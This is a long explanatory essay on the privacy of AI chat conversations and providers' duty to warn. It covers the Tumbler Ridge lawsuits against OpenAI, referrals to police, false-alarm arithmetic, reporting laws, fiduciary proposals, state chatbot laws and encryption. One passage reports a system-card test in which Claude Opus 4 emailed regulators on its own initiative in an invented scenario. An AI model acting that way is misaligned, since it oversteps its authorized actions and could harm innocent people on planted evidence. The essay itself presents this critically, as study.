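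Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She wounded about two dozen others. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

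Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks later and came away disappointed. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, then wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, that in June 2025 the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required. She added that the company had made those rules more flexible over the previous several months and would refer the same account if it found it today.

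The phrase "several months" in her letter suggests that OpenAI loosened its test before February 10. If so, it could have checked the accounts it had recently banned against the new test. Altman agreed to such a review and to a direct contact for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only in March, at Solomon's request, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

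The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have in June 2025. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so "imminent" was a poor description of the threat, even though the employees who were worried turned out to be right. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts contained similar material from people who never hurt anyone, and nobody can know what a police visit would have achieved. But the ban had the foreseeable weakness of ending the company's view of the account it was worried about while leaving the person free to open another.

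### Does OpenAI owe a therapist's duty?

Victims and their families began suing OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026, and 30 more plaintiffs later brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia and the local school board filed eight claims of their own on September 21. The province mainly alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Its attorney general also complained that OpenAI would not give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

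OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and where the questions about policing, firearms and mental health treatment arose (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Those reasons are reasonable, but the move would also take the cases from California, whose courts first established the duty to warn, to Canada, where the duty is not firmly recognized.

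Second, the company argues that it has no such duty anywhere. It denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7 (IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026)). It has made a similar argument in a woman's Florida lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

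When British Columbia sued OpenAI, no court had applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The older law gives OpenAI a good deal of support. The Tarasoff ruling imposed a duty on the killer's therapists but not on the campus police who had let him go, and a company that reviews and bans an account looks more like the police. A 1985 California statute also narrowed the rule, making therapists liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Published accounts of the June 2025 conversations describe scenarios of gun violence but no named victim, so a human therapist who heard the same things might have escaped liability too.

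The plaintiffs have a stronger case on what OpenAI knew. Therapists objected to Tarasoff largely because it could make them liable for dangers they had failed to predict, but the plaintiffs say OpenAI employees did predict the danger and said so. The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a responsibility when it chose to look for violent users, since American courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessly performing a protective task they had no duty to begin. The plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI's carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on its monitoring. Reliance would be hard to show because the victims presumably did not know about the monitoring.

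That argument also has an uncomfortable consequence. If monitoring creates liability, a provider could protect itself by monitoring less.

The accusation that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooter depends less on any duty to call the police, because it concerns what ChatGPT wrote. According to CP24, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It adds that after several cautious answers she complained about the newer version and said she would use another AI model. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

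These numbers weaken the charge that ChatGPT was a willing accomplice, but they may support the charge of negligence, because 1,800 refusals mean that OpenAI's software flagged her requests many times. How many of the refusals concerned violence, and how many came before the ban, would matter. The fall in her use is also ambiguous, since she may have taken the same questions to a competitor.

### A report that led to an arrest

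A Florida case shows a referral working much as OpenAI intends. According to a police affidavit, a user named Darren Zhou repeatedly told ChatGPT, starting in March 2026, that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He described waiting by her car to shoot her when she came back from volleyball practice. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted police in Palm Beach County in May (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*).

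Local officers identified the woman and learned that she had been receiving anonymous texts since the breakup, including one that read "Cant wait to smell you". They arrested Zhou that month for stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August, and a judge sentenced him to eight years of probation.

Zhou's conversations met almost any test for reporting a user to the police. He had a particular victim, a method and an occasion, and he kept returning to the plan for weeks. The police could also check what he had written against the texts on the woman's phone, so they were not relying on a chatbot transcript alone. Nobody can prove that he would have attacked her, but it is hard to see why OpenAI should have kept quiet.

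The case also shows that a provider's report can be used in more ways than a therapist's. Police used Zhou's words to ChatGPT both to protect the woman and to support the charges against him. Under the Ninth Circuit's Chase decision, a therapist's warning about a patient does not make the therapist's testimony admissible, but no comparable rule keeps a provider's report from being used as evidence.

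OpenAI made another referral about a man in Brazil who told ChatGPT that he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The FBI passed the information to the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. Such cases become public because they end in court. A referral that frightened a harmless person and went no further would probably leave no public record, so the known cases can't show how often the company is right to report a user.

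### What a therapist knows and a reviewer doesn't

A therapist who hears a threat can ask whether the patient owns a gun, has hurt anyone before or was repeating a line from a film, and she can watch his face while he answers. An OpenAI reviewer reads text that is already written, may not know whether a violent scene belongs to a novel, and can't ask the user without revealing the review.

The reviewer has one advantage, a potentially fuller record. A therapist has her notes and her memory of an hour a week, but a provider may have every word the user typed over several months, day and night. Zhou might never have repeated his plan to a person who could react.

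Therapists study for years and can lose their licenses, while OpenAI trains its reviewers on its own policies and calls in clinicians for difficult cases. Calling them in is sensible, but the clinicians, like the reviewers, have never met the user. Even therapists may predict violence poorly, as their professional bodies argued in Tarasoff.

The largest practical difference between therapists and AI providers is what they can do before calling the police. A therapist can see the patient again the next day, bring in a relative, suggest medication or arrange a hospital bed. A provider's reviewer can only ban the account or leave it open, and neither gets the user help in person. A provider therefore runs out of alternatives to the police much sooner than a therapist does. Calling the police may also send armed officers to the home of someone who is ill or who was only writing fiction.

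### Why most alarms would be false

ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, nearly all of whom will never attack anybody. When attackers are that rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. A therapist, by contrast, sees perhaps a few dozen patients, all of whom came because something was wrong.

The following numbers, apart from the first, are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of OpenAI's performance.

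- ChatGPT has 1 billion users in a given week.
- One user in a million is planning serious violence and reveals it in a conversation that week, which makes 1,000 people.
- The software flags 99 percent of those people.
- It wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else.
- Human reviewers then refer 95 percent of the dangerous people they see, and clear 99 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
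|---|---|---|
| Users that week | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Referred after human review | about 940 | about 10,000 |

The share of flagged users who are dangerous is:

990 ÷ (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Human review is the obvious reply, and it is a good one. Among the people whom reviewers refer, the dangerous share is:

940 ÷ (940 + 10,000) ≈ 0.086, or about one in twelve.

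Review makes a referral almost ninety times as likely to be right, but the police would still visit eleven harmless people for each dangerous one, and 10,000 harmless people every week. The assumption about reviewers may also be too optimistic. They work from the same text as the software, and both could misclassify a convincing piece of violent fiction as a threat.

Reviewing a million flags at five minutes each would also take about 83,000 hours, or a full-time week for more than 2,000 people. In 2025, OpenAI described its review team as small.

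Two hundred referrals in a quarter come to about 15 a week, against nearly 11,000 in the table, so OpenAI's real practice must be far more selective than the example. A strict test avoids reporting a great many harmless people, and patterns that build up over weeks, as Zhou's did, are much better evidence than a single flag. But a strict test also misses cases, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge account. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's threshold is reasonable without knowing how many of the 200 referrals were justified and how many cases the reviewers considered and dropped.

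### Laws that would require a report

American law mostly permits these reports but does not require them. For example, if the Stored Communications Act covers AI assistants, its emergency exception permits some reports. No federal statute appears to require a provider to report a user's threat of violence.

The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material is a poor model for reporting threats. Much of that material consists of known images, which software can match against a list. Threats can't be identified this way, and the same sentence may be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue. Police also could not investigate nearly as many vague threats as the number of reports OpenAI makes under that law.

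The European Union comes closer to imposing a general duty to report. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A hosting service that learns of anything raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime has not yet happened. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk. However, the act doesn't require services to search for such information, and lawyers can dispute whether a private exchange with an assistant counts as hosting.

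In June 2026, Canada introduced a bill that would hold chatbot providers liable for harms (McLauchlan, 2026, *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*). Liability can have much the same effect as an explicit reporting duty, because a company that may have to pay for an attack it failed to report, but not for a needless report, has an incentive to report more. In response to Tumbler Ridge, Van Dort (2026) argues in *Closing the Reporting Gap* for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats.

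The gap is real, since OpenAI's leaders could decide in private whether to report a user and answer to nobody until people had died. But if reporting were mandatory, users with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a system that could urge them to get help. Justice Clark feared a similar effect on patients when he dissented in Tarasoff, and the one study linking mandatory duties to higher homicide rates is weak evidence for the same concern. On present evidence, a rule requiring providers to publish their reporting criteria, their referral numbers and some measure of their mistakes would be easier to defend.

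### Help short of the police

AI providers are adding some of the steps short of a police report that therapists can already take. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a "trusted contact", someone an adult user can choose in advance and the company may notify if the user seems to need support. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. Parents cannot read the conversations.

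Alerting a trusted contact is much easier to justify than a secret referral because the user has consented to it. It works better for suicide risk than for violence, since people planning a murder are unlikely to nominate someone to stop them, and the contact may be the intended victim. The woman who told ChatGPT about her drinking could also have named her husband before the marriage failed, and an alert might then tell him what she was hiding.

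ChatGPT can also change its answers as a risk becomes clearer. It uses short "safety summaries" to carry relevant context from one conversation to another. In OpenAI's tests of cases involving harm to others, safe responses improved by 52 percent. Evaluators gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but imperfect, and a mistake in one could carry over into later conversations. The summaries also add to the sensitive records the company holds.

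In October 2026 OpenAI said it would let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence and give more guarded answers to people whose recent chats showed warning signs. Ending a conversation stops ChatGPT from helping the user with a plan, but also removes any chance of it talking the person down. Van Rootselaar's case shows the difficulty. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT became more cautious with her in her last months, she said she would go elsewhere.

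### When the model makes the report

In all these cases, people at the company decide whether to contact the police. An assistant with access to email could, in principle, contact the police without anyone at the company deciding to.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model emailed regulators to report fraud. In the invented scenario, the model worked for a drug company that was falsifying clinical trial results, and it had an email tool and instructions to act boldly. The best argument against letting a model do this for real is that the evidence could be fake then too. Someone could plant false documents for the model to find, and it might accuse an innocent person before anybody had checked.

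Anthropic and OpenAI have both told their models not to report users on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe wrongdoing to outsiders could in principle be right once other options have run out. For now, it tells Claude to essentially rule out unauthorized reports, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object openly or refuse to continue. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, took a similar position in 2025 and said that models should not appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

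These rules do not change the provider's own reporting system. The software that selects ChatGPT conversations for review already includes reasoning models, so an AI may well be the first to flag a user as suspicious. A human reviewer must agree before OpenAI contacts the police, and a court can later question that reviewer about the decision.

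## Duties proposed for assistant providers, 2016 to 2026

Some proposals would restrict what a provider itself does with a conversation, which neither a privilege nor the Fourth Amendment would do. They would do this either by law or by having the service designed so that the company never holds a record it can read.

### Information fiduciaries

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin sketched the best-known legal proposal on his blog, Balkinization, in 2014 and developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary must act in the interest of someone who trusts them with something valuable, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. Balkin (2015) defined an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties toward a person because of the relationship in which they learned that person's information. Doctors and lawyers are the usual examples.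 Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe similar duties because users depend on them and can't see what they do with the data.

He proposed three duties, which would affect the woman who told ChatGPT about her drinking as follows.

- **Care.** OpenAI would have to protect her conversation competently. An open database like the one at Chat & Ask AI would be a breach.
- **Confidentiality.** OpenAI could share her words only with recipients who accept the same duties. An outside contractor who labels her conversation would then owe confidentiality to her, and not just to OpenAI.
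- **Loyalty.** OpenAI could not use what she said against her, for example by helping a liquor company find people who are trying to stop drinking.

Balkin chose this model partly for constitutional reasons. In 2011 the Supreme Court had ruled that a Vermont law restricting the use of pharmacy records for marketing violated free speech, and companies could challenge other privacy laws on the same grounds. But nobody thinks a lawyer has a free speech right to publish a client's secrets. Balkin reasoned that if a company has a similar relationship with its users, the law can restrict what it does with their information.

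Balkin also wanted to limit the third-party doctrine to recipients who are not information fiduciaries, so that a user who confided in a fiduciary would keep her Fourth Amendment protection. If courts accepted his view, it would defeat the argument that a user loses that protection by addressing her words to OpenAI.

A group of Democratic senators introduced a bill based on the idea in December 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, soon appeared to endorse it, according to the Open Markets Institute. His apparent endorsement raises the question of how much the duties would have burdened Facebook.

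In 2019, Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, doubted that Facebook resembled a doctor. A doctor can earn a living without working against the patient, but Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising, which gave it a reason to collect as much as it could about its users and keep them on the site. Its directors also owed duties to shareholders, who wanted that income to grow.

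A strict duty of loyalty would therefore outlaw the business, while a weak one would change little. Khan and Pozen thought Balkin had chosen the weak version, since he would still allow targeted advertising and mainly wanted to stop companies from betraying or manipulating people. They concluded that the model "could cure at most a small fraction of the problems" with online platforms. They also feared that legislators would adopt it instead of something stronger, such as breaking up the largest companies.

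In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), the law professor Andrew Tuch responded to the objection that a duty to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. He argued that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a statute protecting users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as any other statute does. Banks and investment advisers have shareholders too, and many owe fiduciary duties to their clients. This seems a good answer to the objection, but it leaves open how strict the duty of loyalty should be.

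The dilemma is milder for an AI provider funded by subscriptions than it was for Facebook, because the provider can be loyal to its users and still get paid. It returns when the provider sells ads, as OpenAI does on its free and cheapest plans. Training on the woman's conversation is harder to classify. She may benefit from a better model next year, but so will the company and everyone else, and only she bears the risk that the model repeats something she said. A duty of loyalty doesn't settle whether OpenAI may train on her conversation, so that question would need its own rule.

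### Judging a flow of information by its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a way to work out such rules in a 2004 article and a 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. People often share personal information without feeling wronged, but they object when it goes somewhere the norms of the original setting don't allow. Nissenbaum called respect for those norms contextual integrity.

To apply the test, one describes a flow of information by five features: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the kind of information, and the condition on which it is shared. When a patient tells a therapist in confidence about her drinking, all five fit the norms of the setting. If the therapist tells the patient's employer, the obvious changes are to the sender and recipient, but the disclosure also breaks the condition of confidence. A new practice that departs from the norms is suspect, though Nissenbaum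 would accept it if it served the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

The test explains what was wrong at Crisis Text Line better than an argument about anonymity does. People in distress had written to a crisis service, and the service shared their words with Loris, a company that made customer service software. Sharing them broke the norms of the setting even if nobody at Loris could have identified any of the texters.

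An AI assistant is a harder case because it has no single setting. A user may ask for a soup recipe, then for help with a letter to her landlord, and then whether she is drinking too much. An ad beside the answer is normal if this is like web search, but outrageous if it is like therapy. OpenAI already draws a similar distinction under a rule it wrote itself, which keeps ads away from conversations about health.

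Expectations also change. Some of the people in Kwesi's interviews thought HIPAA covered their chats, so they were evidently applying the norms of a clinic. If users hear often enough that companies keep and read everything, they may stop expecting anything better, and a test based only on expectations would then permit the practice. Nissenbaum's second step guards against this by considering the setting's purpose. But people will disagree about that purpose, and her theory doesn't specify who should decide. Legislators have so far decided one setting at a time, and a general-purpose assistant doesn't belong to any of the settings they chose.

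### Utah protects the record and Illinois restricts the service

The Utah Code (2025) bars companies that supply mental health chatbots from selling or sharing a Utah user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2025), the law makes exceptions for a health care provider if the user consents, a health plan if the user asks, and service providers that accept obligations like those under HIPAA. The companies also may not use what people type to decide whether to show them an ad or to tailor one. Alston Privacy puts the maximum civil penalty at $2,500 per violation, with other penalties possible under the state's consumer laws.

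This comes closer to a duty of confidentiality than anything else in American chatbot law, and it would have covered much of what BetterHelp did if BetterHelp's questionnaire had been a chatbot. It still lets the supplier read the conversations and train its own models on them, because using them in-house does not count as selling or sharing them.

The act is also limited to mental health. It covers generative AI that converses much as a therapist would, if the supplier presents it as offering therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would see it that way. An app sold as a digital counselor is clearly covered. OpenAI would presumably argue that ChatGPT isn't, although many people use it as a counselor. A Salt Lake City user's message could therefore have statutory protection in one app but not in another.

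Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 with House Bill 1806, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but may not let it treat patients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* lists the Illinois law with a similar one from Nevada. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that in 2026 Nebraska barred chatbot services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care, and Maine reserved therapy for licensed professionals.

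These laws may serve their main purpose of protecting people from bad treatment, but they do little to keep records of conversations confidential. A company can comply by declaring that its assistant is not a therapist, and users will still confide in it. The disclaimer may even weaken a user's claim that she expected confidentiality.

They also conflict with one of the more careful proposals for protecting conversations. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar at Georgia Tech, told Quartz that special legal protection might make sense if there were a "clear announcement" that the chatbot was acting as a doctor or lawyer. A company that announced its chatbot was acting as a therapist in Illinois or Nebraska could be admitting that it broke state law. To adopt Swire's proposal, a legislature would have to license the assistant, or the professional supervising it, before allowing such an announcement.

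Most other chatbot laws address different dangers. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states as of August, 14 of which require some notice that the user is talking to a machine. Bills introduced in 2026 went further on data, with provisions ranging from limits on collection to bans on selling chat logs or using them for ads (Future of Privacy Forum, *Common Chatbot Provisions*, 2026). An Arizona bill, *House Bill 2410* (2026), would have made communications with AI privileged where the same communications with a human professional would be. No state appears to have enacted a general duty of confidentiality for conversation records like the one New York has for library records.

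### The People-First Chatbot Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced on July 9. It follows a model bill, endorsed by more than 70 organizations, that the Consumer Federation of America published in January. The Act would apply to general-purpose assistants, so nobody would have to decide whether a conversation counted as therapy.

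Under the bill, a provider could not sell a user's chat log or use it to choose or customize an ad. It could not keep the log for more than five years unless the law required it, and would have to delete it on request. It could not train on minors' conversations, or on adults' without their consent. The request for consent must stand alone, refusing must take no more steps than agreeing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. A pop-up with the training switch already on, like Anthropic's in 2025, would almost certainly not meet these requirements. The provider could not charge users more or give them a worse product for refusing.

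A government could compel a provider to produce conversations only with a warrant under the wiretap statute, section 2518 of the federal criminal code, which is harder to obtain than an ordinary warrant. Investigators must show that other methods have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous, and they must limit how much irrelevant conversation they collect. This would give a woman's chat history roughly the same protection as her telephone calls.

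According to the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, the bill would prevent companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant. But the section itself only limits what a government may compel, so OpenAI could apparently still report a user on its own initiative. The section has no provision on subpoenas from private litigants, and the list of prohibitions doesn't stop a provider's staff from reading conversations.

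The oddest provision forbids a provider to claim that a user's conversations are confidential. This fairly reflects current conditions, and it would protect people who might otherwise believe a marketing slogan. But the ban has no exception for a company that can't read its users' chats, so it would stop that company from telling customers the main reason to choose its product.

Individuals could sue for up to $10,000 per violation of the data rules, or for their actual losses if these were greater. If a provider sold the logs of 100,000 people and each recovered the maximum for one violation, it would owe:

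100,000 × $10,000 = $1 billion.

Providers would surely object to that figure and to losing the advertising that helps pay for free accounts. The second objection matters because people who can't afford a subscription or a therapist may rely on free assistants most. The bill would still allow ads that aren't based on the conversation, which earn less but might earn enough to support those accounts. It had not passed either chamber by the time of Gluck and Fryc's list. A narrower federal proposal from June would ban the sale of health and location data entered into AI systems, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*. It would not restrict a provider's own use of the data.

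### Three ways for a provider to hold less

Librarians found that the surest way to protect readers' privacy was to delete the records linking readers to books. An AI provider can go further, in three main ways, by never holding a readable copy of a conversation.

The simplest protection is to run the model on the user's own device. Apple and Google both do this on some phones for small tasks such as summarizing text, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open model and use it offline. No provider receives the words, so none can review them, leak them or hand them over. The drawback is lower quality, since a phone can run only a much smaller model than a data center can.

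Storing conversations on the user's device is a weaker measure. ChatGPT's desktop app does this by default, according to Fortune (2026), but the model runs on OpenAI's servers, so the app still sends the conversation there.

A second method is to encrypt the saved history with a key that the provider doesn't have. The app creates the key from the user's password and scrambles each conversation before uploading it. ExpressVPN's assistant, ExpressAI, works this way, and the company says that neither it nor its cloud providers can read the saved chats. Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, also encrypts its users' history. If a court ordered either company to produce an old conversation, the court should receive only scrambled text.

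Encryption of this kind protects the conversation only after the model has answered. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that the provider is still at one end of the conversation. The provider could therefore copy the question as it arrives, whatever it later did with the history.

Secure hardware is meant to close that gap. A typical system works in four steps:

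1. The provider publishes the software that will handle the conversation, so that outsiders can check that it keeps no copies.
2. The server's chip runs this software in a sealed part of its memory and signs a digital fingerprint of it.
3. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
4. If they match, the app encrypts the question so that only the sealed software can open it. The model answers, and the software erases the text.

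Apple uses a version of this, Private Cloud Compute, for requests too large for its phones, and Meta has built one for AI features in WhatsApp. Users have to trust the chip and the people who inspected the software, rather than the operator's promise. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed memory, usually with physical access to the machine. A mass search of conversations is therefore much harder than on an ordinary server, but not impossible.

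### What OpenAI promised and what it released

In November 2025, while fighting The New York Times's demand for 20 million conversations, OpenAI announced long-term plans that included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device. Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, wrote in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that such features would help keep conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". He added that automated systems would look for danger and might pass serious cases to a small team of human reviewers.

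The two statements can't both be true of the same conversation. If software can send a reviewer the text when it detects a threat, the conversation is inaccessible only until the software flags it. That may be a sensible compromise, but OpenAI would define what counts as a threat, and a court might order it to broaden that definition.

Business customers got the first results. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, software that looks for misuse across many related requests. The text stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the text. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review.

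This came after Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models in June. Anthropic then planned to let business customers hold that data themselves, and in the meantime allowed eligible ones to use the models with no retention. Within a few months, Anthropic and a competitor had thus both concluded that they could look for patterns of misuse without keeping the text themselves.

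However, OpenAI's developer documentation allows it to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It may then keep their text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. It may also let staff read text that its software has flagged, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must first notify the customer in writing.

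The new system does not cover personal ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In October 2026, consumers got a much weaker protection, "locked chats", which hide chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that locking a chat adds no end-to-end encryption and changes neither how long OpenAI keeps it nor whether OpenAI trains on it. The lock does not protect a chat from a subpoena, but it does protect it from a husband who picks up his wife's laptop, and for many people he is the likelier threat. More than a year after Stuckey's announcement, OpenAI does not appear to have released the encryption he described for personal accounts.

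### What the provider would no longer see

The most serious drawback of private computing is that it makes safety monitoring harder. OpenAI could report Darren Zhou's plan to murder his former girlfriend because its employees could read it. If OpenAI had received only a category and a severity score, it could have banned him, but it would have had little to tell the FBI. A business customer can investigate an alert by checking its own records, but nobody supervises a person with a private account in this way, so only the suspect could explain the alert.

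Encrypting history would also make memory harder to provide. ChatGPT can recall last month's conversation because OpenAI can process it. With encrypted history, the user's device would have to find the relevant passages and send them with each new question. This is possible, but slower and more awkward when someone switches between a phone and a laptop. People who forgot their passwords would lose their history. Users of OpenAI's locked chats already face this drawback, one of the main ones of encryption, without getting the benefit, since resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes those chats.

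The essay *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* points out that OpenAI would also lose training data and some ways of choosing ads. These losses probably explain the slow progress for consumers better than any technical obstacle, although the company has not said so.

The newspapers suing OpenAI and the families in Tumbler Ridge would also lose evidence. The families would have had to hope that the killer's own devices still held her conversations. Some of this loss is avoidable. Users could donate conversations for research, and someone harmed by an assistant could produce her own copy, but voluntary disclosure would not supply the conversations of an attacker who had died.

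The same essay warns that encryption may not last without a law to protect it. A court can't make a company produce text it is unable to read, but a government might order the company to redesign its service so that it can read future conversations. Keeping conversations confidential would therefore require both encryption and a legal duty.

### One disclosure in four records

Suppose the woman and her husband are now contesting custody in New York. Before the dispute began, she told a therapist that she used to drink heavily, borrowed a library book about it, and described it to ChatGPT twice, once in an ordinary chat with the default settings and once in a temporary chat. The table applies if her library deletes loan records when books are returned, the therapist follows HIPAA, and there is no emergency.

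| | Therapist's record | Library loan | Ordinary chat | Temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | The therapist; staff and insurers may see parts of the main chart | Library staff, for library business | OpenAI's software; staff and contractors for safety, support, legal matters and model improvement | OpenAI's software; staff for safety and legal matters |
| How long it lasts | Usually several years, under state rules | Until she returns the book | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
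| Can her husband get it from the holder? | Only if she consents or a judge finds that privilege does not apply | With a subpoena or court order, while the record exists | Unclear; not if the Stored Communications Act applies | Same as for an ordinary chat, while a copy exists |
| Can the police get it from the holder? | With legal process, though privilege may keep it out of court | With a subpoena or court order, while the record exists | OpenAI requires a warrant | Same, while a copy exists |
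| Can her husband get it from her? | She can claim privilege | His lawyer can ask what she read, if it is relevant | Yes, if it is relevant | Usually no copy to hand over, but his lawyer can ask what she wrote |
| Can the police get it from her? | They can search her devices for messages or copies, subject to privilege | They may find the book or a receipt | With a warrant for her phone, or her consent | Little to find unless she saved or copied it |

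The first row favors the therapist and the library, but the row about what her husband can get from her matters most in an ordinary custody case. If the conversation is still in her history, his lawyer can request it from her in discovery without having to win an argument about the Stored Communications Act. She would have to produce it even if it were encrypted with a key only she held, because she can open it.

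Privilege protects what she told the therapist but not the fact that she drank, so the husband's lawyer can ask her about her drinking under oath, and she has to answer truthfully. The chat does more damage than the fact alone if it gives details, such as how much she drank on a night when she was looking after the children, or if it contradicts her testimony.

She also can't safely delete the ordinary chat now. Once she expects a dispute, the duty to keep evidence applies to her as it did to OpenAI, and a judge who learned that she had erased a conversation might assume its contents were damaging to her. The temporary chat's expiry is much easier to defend, because she chose that setting before there was anything to preserve. The temporary chat resembles the library loan in this respect, except that OpenAI keeps its copy for up to 30 days, during which the police can ask the company to preserve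 it.
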